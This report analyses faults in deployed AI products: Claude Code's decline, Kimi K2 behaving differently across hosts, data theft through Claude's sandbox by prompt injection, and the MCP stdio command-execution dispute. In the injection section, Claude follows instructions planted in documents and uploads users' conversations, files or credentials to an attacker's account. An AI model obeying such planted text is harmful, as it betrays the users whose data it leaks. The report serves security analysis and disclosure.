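Privacy rules slowed the work in 2025. To protect users, Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. As a result, the engineers often could not examine the bad answers they were trying to explain. Complaints without an example helped little, and the company later credited detailed community reports with helping it isolate the bugs. In 2026 it again thanked users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

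Measurements by outside companies didn't locate the fault either. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Both results may be right, because a product can get worse while its successive models stay about equally good at writing secure code. But Nolan does not say whether either firm used Claude Code or the API, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the fault was in the model or the application.

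Nolan writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many customers suspected that the company was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic admitted that demand had strained its infrastructure, but attributed the decline in Claude Code to the three changes. Less reasoning does save computing power, so the suspicion about motive is not absurd. But even if Anthropic lowered the default level of reasoning to save money, the fault would still be in the application, where it made that change.

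After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. Such checks could catch a misrouted request, but if they tested only the API, they would have missed all three faults of 2026, because the API was working normally. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it will test every change to its system prompt on each model separately.

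## Kimi K2 on other companies' servers: when the host changes how a model behaves

Anthropic could trace Claude's faults because it controlled the weights and most of the software around them. With an open-weight model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, that control is split, because any company can download the weights and rent out access to the model. Few people can run Kimi K2 themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot's guide gives 16 GPUs as the smallest installation for one common setup. Most users therefore go through a host, and in 2025 users found that Kimi K2 worked well on some hosts and badly on others.

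### How the same weights give different results

The differences were clearest in tool calls. To use the shoe shop's order lookup, for example, the model writes a short piece of structured text, which the host's software has to recognise and turn into a real call. One wrong character can break the call, whereas the same error in an ordinary sentence might go unnoticed.

Users often suspect that a host is cutting costs at their expense through *quantization*, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits. This rounding changes the model's answers slightly, but OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, has checked billions of tool calls and seen no measurable harm to them from quantization alone, according to *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026). Moonshot AI itself publishes some versions with 4-bit weights, including the one described in *Kimi K2.6*, so a host that runs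 those versions at four bits is using the precision the developer chose.

Sampling settings, such as temperature (randomness), caused more trouble. After releasing Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot received many reports of odd benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong settings. The company then made its own API require a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering.

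The *chat template* is a less familiar source of faults. A model receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers that show who is speaking and where each turn begins. The template is a small program that assembles this text. Moonshot writes it and publishes it with the weights, but it runs on the host's servers, so it doesn't clearly belong to either company. If the host's software uses it incorrectly, the model receives text in a format it wasn't trained on.

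After the model generates its output, a *parser* picks out the tool calls. Oliva blames parsers for the differences between hosts more often than quantization. The faulty parser is usually part of the inference engine, the shared program that many hosts use to run models, so a host may have introduced the fault just by installing the engine.

### What Moonshot's verifier measures

In 2025 Moonshot released a test called K2 Vendor Verifier, so that customers could compare hosts on more than price and speed. It works in three steps:

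1. Moonshot sends a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of available tools, to its own API and records every reply.
2. A tester sends the same requests to another host.
3. The verifier compares the two sets of replies on whether the model called a tool and whether the call was well formed.

The full set has 4,000 requests. EvalScope, a testing toolkit, includes a version with half of them.

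The measure of *when* the model calls a tool treats the official API's decisions as correct. Suppose the official API calls a tool in 1,286 of the 4,000 requests, and a host does so in 1,200, including 1,000 of the same requests. The host's precision is 1,000 out of 1,200 (83%) and its recall is 1,000 out of 1,286 (78%). The verifier combines these into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is about 80%. A perfect score is unrealistic because even Moonshot's own standard and "Turbo" endpoints called tools 1,286 and 1,301 times on the same requests, so they disagreed at least 15 times.

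For the other, simpler measure, the verifier counts how many of the host's tool calls match the tool's schema, a description of the inputs the tool accepts.

A low score shows that a host behaves differently from Moonshot, but doesn't identify the cause. Statistical tests of whether two endpoints serve the same model have the same limitation because, as Wu and colleagues point out, text alone cannot prove which component changed.

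### Results from several hosts

Hosts' results can change quickly, as they did for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a 30-question mathematics exam 32 times on each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores on two dates.

| Host | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
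|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

One question is worth 3.3 points, so Parasail's gap and Amazon's decline mean little. Azure scored low because its servers ran an old version of vLLM, a widely used inference engine. That version ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and ran every request at medium. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of models, so its weights were not quite the same as the others'.

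An exam like this can also miss faults in tool calling. In *Provider Variance*, OpenRouter's Clark (2025) reported that hosts differed much more in tool calling than standard benchmarks suggest. In October 2025, hosts of Kimi K2 still differed in how often the model used the tools customers offered it. In real traffic, Clark found a pattern similar to the one in Moonshot's tests.

### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

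vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the official results with vLLM. On Moonshot's standard API the model made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. On vLLM it attempted only 248, of which 218 were valid. That is 17% of the official number.

When the model attempted a call, it got the form right 88% of the time, so the main problem was that it seldom attempted one.

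The engineer ran the chat template outside vLLM and sent the finished text to the model through a more basic endpoint. Most of the failures disappeared even though the weights and the inference engine stayed the same, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template.

Kimi's template adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but only if the program running it switches on an option. Moonshot's code accepted this option through a catch-all for extra settings and did not declare it by name. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a template declares, so it dropped this one without warning. The prompt therefore ended with the user's message, and the model often just continued the conversation in plain text.

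Another fault appeared in conversations that already contained a tool call. A message that makes a call often has no other text, and vLLM converted this empty text into a list with an empty item. Moonshot's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list, including its brackets, into the model's input.

The parser was also too strict. Kimi K2 is supposed to label a call with an ID such as "functions.search:2", but it sometimes wrote "search:2". When vLLM's parser found no full stop in the ID, it discarded a call that was otherwise valid. The fault was partly in the model, which, according to Moonshot, tends to copy unfamiliar ID formats from earlier in the conversation. Users of the official API never saw the problem because that API renames old IDs before passing them to the model.

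| Fault | Moonshot's part | vLLM's part | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker for the assistant's turn | The template did not declare the option | It dropped the option silently | Moonshot declared the option; the engineer submitted a patch letting standard options through |
| A list printed into the input | The template could handle only plain text | It turned empty text into a list | Moonshot's template now accepts both |
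| Rejected tool-call IDs | The model copies unfamiliar IDs | The parser accepted only one format | Hosts should rename old IDs; the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser |

These repairs required both projects, because only vLLM could relax its parser and only Moonshot could change the files it publishes with its weights. It is hard to call either side careless over the missing marker, since each had followed a reasonable rule that the other's code did not handle.

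After Moonshot updated its files, the engineer ran the verifier again. The model attempted 1,325 calls and 1,007 were valid, according to the post's final table, though its text gives 971. The first number is 76% of the attempted calls and 78% of the official total. (The post also lists an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, but that counts every request that finished, whether or not its tool call was valid.)

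The model now called tools about as often as it should, but the share of well-formed calls had fallen from 88% to 76%. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools missing from the request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. The post describes this as a known hallucination of the model. Moonshot's API prevents it with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of any such tool. vLLM had no equivalent, and the two teams were working to add one.

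### A defect in the model or a mistake in running it?

Moonshot fears that trust in open models will collapse if users cannot tell a model's defects from mistakes in running it. It mainly worries that people will blame Kimi for hosts' errors, which clearly happened. But the calls to missing tools show that people can also blame a host for the model's defects. Someone who compared a vLLM host with the official API would have blamed the host, although the weights had produced the bad call and Moonshot's extra software was hiding the same tendency on its own service.

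The verifier has this bias because it treats the official API as the standard. That API includes the weights, the Enforcer, the renaming of IDs and whatever else Moonshot has added, so a host that runs the published weights and template exactly as supplied can still fail. If the official API calls a tool when it shouldn't, a host that doesn't call the tool loses marks.

Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the test as a service to customers but also promotes the official API as much better at tool calling. Anyone can rerun the test to check the scores, but a neutral body might have chosen a different standard.

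Fireworks AI, which hosts Kimi K2.5, advises other companies not to trust a published chat template until they have compared it with the developer's API. Its report *The Benchmark Gap* describes a fault in which the model occasionally stopped in the middle of its reasoning without making the planned tool call. Fireworks fixed this by blocking the tokens that end an answer while the model is reasoning, and says the official API does something similar. The company also suspects a fault in the weights, because K2.5's output remained unstable when the model combined reasoning with tool calls.

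Fireworks, too, admits that on launch day its overloaded servers mistakenly returned empty replies marked as successful instead of telling customers to try again later. Customers could easily have thought the model itself had produced the empty replies. The company reports that it has since matched the official API on Moonshot's tests, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

Clark does not believe that any of OpenRouter's hosts has ever lowered quality on purpose. OpenRouter has reason to defend its hosts because it depends on good relations with them, but the gpt-oss results give his view some support. Azure had no obvious reason to want an old version of vLLM, and it fixed the problem within days of the first results. Willison puts part of the blame on developers, who tend to release weights with, at most, "loose instructions" for running them on a single platform.

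Moonshot has accepted some of this and now promises to give hosts early access to new models and to fix root causes in the inference engines themselves. vLLM could run Kimi K3 on the day it came out in July 2026, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). That is encouraging but not conclusive, because Kimi K2 also had launch-day support and, by Oliva's account, still took weeks to get right.

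### Six checks, none of them for safety

With Kimi K2.6 in 2026, Moonshot released a broader version called Kimi Vendor Verifier. It has six checks:

- **Settings:** whether the host enforces the required sampling settings. A host must pass this before the others count.
- **OCRBench:** a five-minute test of whether the model can read text in images.
- **MMMU Pro:** questions about varied images, to catch errors in how the host prepares pictures for the model.
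- **AIME 2025:** mathematics problems with very long answers, which expose rounding and memory faults that short tests miss.
- **Tool calls:** the two measures from the original verifier.
- **SWE-Bench:** complete programming tasks. Moonshot has not released this check, because it depends on a separate test environment.

Moonshot publishes its own scores as a reference, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025. A full run took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs.

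None of the six measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a host could pass them all and still answer requests that the original model would refuse. Studies of other models suggest this is a real possibility. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest of these models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

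Speed settings can also change how a model behaves. Kimi K2 and many other large models are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each token, and a host can save time by using even fewer. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested this in vLLM on nine models, not including Kimi K2. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed. But under one type of jailbreak, the share of harmful requests answered rose significantly in three of the models, by 6.6 to 18.4 percentage points. Two others became safer, including Moonlight, a much smaller Moonshot model.

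Some changes matter only when a host takes them to extremes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals when the server stored its working memory of the conversation with fewer bits. Google's Gemma 2 9B refused about 73% of harmful requests at both full precision and four bits, but only 13% at two bits. Processing several requests together hardly matters. Kadadekar (2026) found in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* that it altered about 0.16% of results once a reviewer had removed scoring errors.

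Quantization also doesn't change safety behaviour in a predictable direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. One copy gave in more often to one kind of attack, another's rate of complying with jailbreak prompts was 10.3 points lower, and the third showed no significant change. Kaya concludes that testers have to compare each copy with its own original. They also need many prompts, because even 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts while the overall rate stayed the same.

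At least one study, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has compared safety across providers of the same named models. It tested three unofficial resellers that claimed to offer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Some of their endpoints scored lower for harmfulness than the official API, while others scored nearly twice as high. Zhang and colleagues could not identify the cause. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they checked failed an identity test, so some of the resellers may have been serving a different model.

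Moonshot could add a refusal check to its verifier, but it would then have to decide which refusals count as correct. The InfoOps Bench tests showed that Moonshot's own API blocks some prompts critical of China. If that API remained the standard, an American host would score lower for answering them. The original weights, run at their published precision without filters, would be a better reference for a host's safety.

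## Data theft through Claude's file tool: a model safety issue or a product vulnerability?

Moonshot and vLLM each had to fix part of the tool-calling fault in Kimi K2. In the next case, Anthropic controlled every part of the product, but the flaw involved both its model and its software, and Anthropic took reports about those through different channels.

### A ticket closed within an hour

By October 2025 Anthropic had given Claude's code-running tool internet access. The tool runs code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. By default, the sandbox could contact only a short list of approved addresses, meant mainly for downloading software packages. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first address on the list was Anthropic's API.

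Developers can store files through that API. Each request carries a key, a secret code that identifies an account, and the file goes to that account. The sandbox did not check whose key Claude was using. *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's report on Embrace The Red, describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker plants instructions and their own key in a document, and the victim asks Claude to summarise it. Claude follows the planted instructions, gathers private material and uploads it to the attacker's account. In Rehberger's demonstration, the stolen material was the victim's latest conversation with Claude.

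Rehberger reported this on 25 October through HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bug bounty. An hour later the ticket was closed as out of scope, on the grounds that this was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed. He wrote that safety protects people from accidents while security protects them from adversaries, and here the default network setting let an attacker take private data.

Anthropic changed its answer after he published his findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. On 30 October it told him that data theft of this kind was in scope and that closing the ticket had been a process error.

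Rehberger's distinction explains why a security team should have looked at the report, but not which layer was at fault. People who jailbreak a model are adversaries too, and the weakness they exploit may be entirely in the model's weights.

### The same route in Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, which can read and edit the files in a folder the user chooses. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, showed that the same kind of theft worked in Cowork. In the demonstration, Claude read a document containing text hidden from human readers, then sent a loan estimate with personal details to another account without asking the user to approve anything. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger found but had not fixed it.

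Press reports confused the products involved. Rehberger found the original flaw in the Code Interpreter, the tool that runs code for Claude's ordinary chat app, but Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traced it to Claude Code. The two products have different sandboxes, so a test of Claude Code would not have shown whether the chat app was safe.

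Anthropic had advised Cowork users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor said it went public because of this advice, since Anthropic was marketing Cowork to people who aren't programmers and encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. PromptArmor agreed with Simon Willison that it was unfair to expect such users to spot an attack.

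Anthropic then said it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine (the simulated computer in which Cowork runs code) and how it interacts with the API, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, confirms the flaw and describes the repair. Requests from the virtual machine to Anthropic's API now pass through a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the temporary token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. Rehberger had suggested a similar restriction in October, under which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

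Cowork was therefore repaired, but it is less clear whether the chat app, where Rehberger first found the flaw, has been. Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, reported on 18 March that the upload route still worked there, almost five months after Rehberger's ticket. This attack delivered the planted instructions through a specially made link instead of a document. Anthropic fixed the link problem first, and Luz's report, last updated on 27 May, describes the remaining issues as "currently being addressed". Anthropic describes its new proxy as part of Cowork and does not say whether the chat app has an equivalent.

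The mistaken closure explains little of this delay, because Anthropic reversed it after five days and still launched Cowork with the same weakness about eleven weeks later. The company has not explained why. The repair may have been difficult, or the people building Cowork may not have known about a flaw reported in another product.

### Which repair would have stopped the theft?

The theft depended on two faults. Claude followed instructions planted in a document, and the sandbox let it upload files to an account that did not belong to the user. A complete fix for either fault would have stopped the theft, but one was available only for the sandbox.

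The model receives the user's request and the document as a single text. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the document but can't rule this out, because its output is probabilistic.

The tests on Claude fit this description. Rehberger's attack worked on the first try, then failed for a while because Claude treated the planted text as suspicious, and worked again after he rewrote it. PromptArmor demonstrated its main attack on Haiku, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Opus 4.5 was known to resist planted instructions better, but in a separate test it also uploaded customer records to an attacker's account.

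Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. The success rate was 5% to 6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

Even 0.1% is a problem when attacks are cheap. Suppose that rate applied to this theft, and that 1,000 people each asked Claude to read a malicious document. The attacker could expect one success on average and, if the attempts were independent, would have a 63% chance of at least one. (The benchmark covers other attacks as well, so the real rate for this one could be higher or lower.)

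The proxy compares the token on each request with the one issued to the virtual machine, and blocks the request if they don't match. This check doesn't depend on detecting malicious instructions, so it gives the same result whether Claude obeys planted instructions once in a thousand times or every time. The login requirement for the shoe shop's order lookup would work the same way.

An Anthropic test in February 2026 gives another reason to put the limit outside the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user this time, so training a model to distrust documents would not have helped it detect the attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses Claude could reach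 would have stopped the theft. A test of one prompt can't show how often such tricks work in general, but the argument for those limits does not depend on the rate.

Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more. Most of those approvals may have been correct, but a tired user could easily approve an action that steals data.

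The check also had to be in the right part of the application, the virtual machine where the request starts, because software there can identify the request as coming from the victim's session. Anthropic could not remove its API from the approved list, because Cowork needs the API to function. Its servers could not easily detect the theft either, because an upload with the attacker's key looks like the attacker storing their own file.

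The new proxy firmly blocks only the route it covers. Rehberger thought that other addresses on the chat sandbox's approved list might allow similar thefts. A hijacked Claude could also damage files in the user's shared folder, or misuse any email account or other service the user had connected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) points out that approving a domain grants access to every function available through it, so an engineer who wants firm limits has to consider each function. Training the model to resist planted instructions reduces all these risks without eliminating any of them.

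The first reply to Rehberger was right about part of the cause, because Claude should not have obeyed the document. But calling the flaw a model safety issue directed attention away from the layer where Anthropic later made an effective fix.

### How three companies divide their reports

A company's bounty rules determine which reports it pays for, and often which team reads them. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's policy covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". It excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks researchers to send to a separate email address.

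The policy does not mention prompt injection. Rehberger's attack involved both a bad response from the model and a bad rule in the infrastructure, so a reader could classify it as either a model safety issue or a product vulnerability. His ticket predates this version of the policy, but the reply cited a policy exclusion, which suggests that the policy already made a similar distinction.

OpenAI initially made a similar division. According to TechTarget, its 2023 bug bounty excluded the content of prompts and responses unless they had a directly verifiable security impact. The company explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". In March 2026, it added a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security programme, which accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private data or take a harmful action (OpenAI, 2026).

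Google announced its own AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. Two of its managers admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" before then, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported. The new rules still confused people. TechRadar lists prompt injection among the flaws Google rewards, while SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists it among the exclusions. Both accounts could be right if Google judges a report by what the attack achieves. Getting Gemini to obey a planted instruction would then earn nothing, but using that instruction to steal someone's email could earn up to $15,000.

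| | Anthropic, May 2026 | Google, October 2025 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and harmful content | Excluded; separate email address | Excluded; feedback button in the product | Generally excluded; occasional private programmes |
| Planted instructions that do no further harm | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded in most cases |
| Planted instructions that lead to data theft | Accepted, according to its reply to Rehberger | Accepted | Accepted if the attack works at least half the time |
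| Reports that fit two categories | No stated rule | One panel pays the higher of the security and abuse rewards | Staff may move a report between programmes |

Google's approach suits Rehberger's flaw best, because a researcher can see that data has been stolen without knowing which layer allowed it. OpenAI also looks at the harm, but it requires a 50% success rate. That rate depends largely on how well the model resists planted instructions, so it is a poor measure of how loose the sandbox's rules are. Rehberger's attack might have failed the requirement while Claude kept refusing, even though the sandbox was just as open throughout. As models become more resistant, fewer attacks will qualify, and a sandbox that lets data out could go unreported for longer. OpenAI does accept some other flaws case by case, and a researcher could report the flaw to its security programme instead.

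### The case for separate channels

It makes sense to handle content problems separately. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google wants such reports to come through the feedback button because it records the model version and the user's context. Google's safety staff need those details to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A security engineer who received the same complaint by email might have to ask for them.

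The two kinds of report also need different evidence. Anthropic's bounty requires steps that its staff can reproduce, which is reasonable for a sandbox vulnerability but would rule out a false statement that the model makes in one conversation out of fifty. A safety researcher would want to test many conversations and measure how often the statement appears. The repairs differ too. An engineer can fix a sandbox vulnerability with a few lines of code, while changing the model's weights may affect its answers on unrelated subjects.

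Bounties also work better when each payment leads to a separate repair. A company that paid for every jailbreak could end up paying for hundreds of rewordings that exploit the same weakness.

Someone reporting a flaw has to diagnose it before they know where to send the report. Rehberger could diagnose this one because the approved addresses were public and he understood how the file service used keys. An ordinary victim would know much less. Anthropic's documentation for the tool told users to stop Claude if it accessed data unexpectedly, and to report problems with the thumbs-down button. Someone who followed that advice during a theft would have rated the model's answer, with no obvious way to say that the network rules were at fault.

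Rehberger correctly identified the network setting as the problem and reported it through the security channel, but his report was still misclassified and his ticket closed. Such a mistake can also disrupt coordinated disclosure. In its policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation, but it does not specify whether this applies after it rejects a report as out of scope. A researcher who has been told that there is no vulnerability can reasonably publish, and attackers then learn of a flaw that nobody is repairing.

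These problems are a stronger argument against making the reporter choose a programme than against having separate teams. The company can inspect both the model and the sandbox, so it is better placed to sort a report than the person who sends it. OpenAI's rules let staff move reports between programmes, which makes sorting the company's job. Anthropic may do the same in practice, but when it first replied to Rehberger, it closed his ticket without passing it on.

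A company is less likely to misclassify a report if researchers test the sandbox without planted instructions. Someone with two accounts could openly ask Claude to send a harmless file from one to the other. If the file arrived, the network rule would be too loose, however well the model resisted planted instructions, and the company would find it much harder to treat the report as a complaint about the model.

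## The Model Context Protocol dispute: repair the shared component or every application?

Anthropic could repair the flaw Rehberger found because it owned both the model and the sandbox. When thousands of products share a component, its maker and the makers of those products can each expect the other to repair a flaw in it. This happened in 2026 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

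Anthropic launched MCP in 2024 as "a universal, open standard for connecting AI systems with data sources" (quoted in Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim*). The standard saves developers from writing a separate connection for every pair of model and tool. Someone writes one *MCP server*, a program that offers the tool in a standard form, and any application with an *MCP client* can use it. Official software development kits (SDKs) supply ready-made code for both servers and clients. By July 2026 developers and their automated systems were downloading these kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

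### A setting that starts a program

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can run remotely or on the same machine as the application. In the local mode, called *stdio*, the application's settings name a program and its arguments. The SDK starts that program and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output. Under the MCP specification, the client launches the server, but no rule limits which program it may launch. If the settings name a program that isn't an MCP server, the SDK still runs it and reports an error afterwards.

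This was reasonable for the original use, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a single application, such as Claude's desktop app, communicating with a process on the same computer. Whoever wrote the setting usually owned the computer and could have started the program without MCP.

Suppose, though, that the software firm behind the shoe shop's chatbot uses the local mode to start its order lookup. At first an engineer writes the program's name into the code, so no customer can change it. Later the firm adds a settings page where each shop can connect its own tools, and passes whatever the shop types to the SDK. Although the SDK has not changed, anyone with access to that page can now choose a program to run on the firm's server, where other shops' data may be stored.

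### OX Security's complaint

In April 2026 OX Security, which sells software security products, reported that many real applications had made this kind of mistake. In some, anyone who could reach the settings page could choose the program to run. Others did not offer the local mode on the page, but their servers still accepted it. Several coding assistants let the model edit the settings file, so planted instructions could make the model change it. OX ran commands on six live services, which is good evidence that the problem is real.

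OX's estimates of the scale are much weaker. It counted more than 150 million downloads and 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* points out that automated builds and mirror sites inflate download counts. Download counts also don't show whether an outsider's input can reach the setting. OX's announcement claims that any developer building on the SDKs inherits the exposure, but OX Security's technical account, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, describes the intended use as a program name fixed by the developer, which an outsider cannot alter. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, fairly calls the finding narrower than the headline suggests. OX also had a commercial interest, since its announcement ends with new product features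 that detect the pattern.

OX's researchers had been working on the problem since November 2025 and had made more than 30 disclosures. The announcement lists CVEs for ten products, all downstream. Three had a patch by then and a fourth had added a warning. The other six were listed only as "Reported". Some maintainers were slow to answer. OX reported a flaw in LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, on 11 January 2026, and says it got its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

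### What Anthropic said, and what has changed since

OX says it repeatedly asked Anthropic for a fix at the source, and that Anthropic declined because the behaviour was "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has put on the record. OX's paraphrase is the source of the fuller position that press reports often attribute to the company, that the local mode is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking input. Anthropic issued no public statement and did not answer VentureBeat's questions.

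The paraphrase is plausible, because the protocol's own documents take a similar position. The Model Context Protocol security policy states that the local mode "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code once someone starts it. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* says the mode "is not inherently vulnerable". It does cover the danger OX complained of, warning that an attacker can put a malicious startup command in an application's configuration and that a proxy service that starts MCP servers can be made to run arbitrary commands. But it leaves safeguards, such as consent dialogs and sandboxes, to the makers of applications and proxy services.

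These documents belong to the project, not to Anthropic alone. Anthropic donated MCP in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, to give it vendor-neutral governance. By the time OX published, Anthropic presumably could no longer change the protocol alone, although OX called only on Anthropic to change it.

A large revision of the protocol followed on 28 July 2026. It mostly concerns servers that clients reach over a network, and none of the changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) restricts which program the local mode may start. Commentators thought the revision gave application developers more security work in general. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports this view from the internet company Akamai, and Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*,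 writes that enforcement has moved from the protocol to "your endpoints and developers".

The most relevant rule predates the complaint. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that applications offering one-click installation must show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. The project adopted this rule without changing the protocol itself. The rule helps when an attacker sends a user a malicious configuration, but it would not protect the software firm in the shoe shop example, because the attacker would be the one clicking "approve".

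### The argument for repairing the SDKs

OX argues that the official SDKs start programs the same way in every supported language, so developers adopt this behaviour without writing it themselves and without any warning from the SDK. It expects many of them to misuse it. "Developers are not security engineers", its researchers said in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, and tens of thousands of them will not each discover the problem alone. OX therefore considers a default that so many people misuse to be a flaw in itself, and argues that one change to the SDKs would protect everyone who builds on them.

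There is decent evidence of misuse. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists five more CVEs of the same kind, reported by other researchers in 2025 and 2026. One was in MCP Inspector, the protocol's official debugging tool, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. But nobody in the dispute has counted the applications that handle the setting safely. Thirty failures among fifty applications would be strong evidence against the design, but among fifty thousand they would more likely reflect mistakes in those thirty applications.

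Whether one change would protect everyone depends on the change, and OX suggested two. In the first, developers would list the permitted commands in advance, and users could only pick from those. This would work because an outsider could no longer introduce a command. But it would also stop people from connecting a coding assistant to a server that the assistant's developer had never heard of, and allowing such connections is a large part of what MCP is for.

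A looser list that names permitted programs but doesn't restrict their arguments would not be enough. Upsonic and Flowise, two tools for building AI agents, already had such lists, and OX bypassed both because some permitted programs can start other programs. OX treats the Flowise case as proof that piecemeal filters in applications are inadequate, but a list supplied by the SDKs would have the same weakness.

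OX's other suggestion was an option with "unsafe" in its name that developers would set to allow arbitrary commands. The option would block nothing once a developer had set it, and the firm with the settings page might well do so. Still, the developer would have to type the word "unsafe", and a colleague reviewing the code could search for it. The change would take little work and might prevent some mistakes, though OX offers no evidence of how many.

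Neither change would protect downstream users "instantly", contrary to OX's claim. An application normally keeps its old copy of the SDK until its developer updates it, and people who run their own copy of the application then have to install the new version. For example, DocsGPT and Letta had repaired their own websites, but OX's advisory still listed the versions that people download and run themselves as vulnerable.

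### The argument for repairing each application

Defenders of the current design reply that the function exists to start programs. According to Patch Day Alert, the security company ARMO compares it to `npm install`, an everyday command that fetches other people's code. Patch Day Alert itself thinks the protocol's designer still bears some responsibility. Penligent, another security vendor, says the problem lies in products that let web pages, model output and configuration launch programs without controls in between.

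They also argue that only the application's developer can know which input to trust. The SDK receives a program name and arguments, which look the same whether an engineer or a stranger wrote them. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* similarly says that the local mode assumes one trusted caller and that nothing in it changes when a second user starts using it.

The remaining premise is that a restriction would either break the local mode or move the problem elsewhere. VentureBeat put this objection in its own words, without quoting Anthropic. If a company had written an MCP server in an unusual language, the SDK might not start it. Any useful list of permitted commands would also have to include Python, and an attacker who can choose the script can do almost anything with Python.

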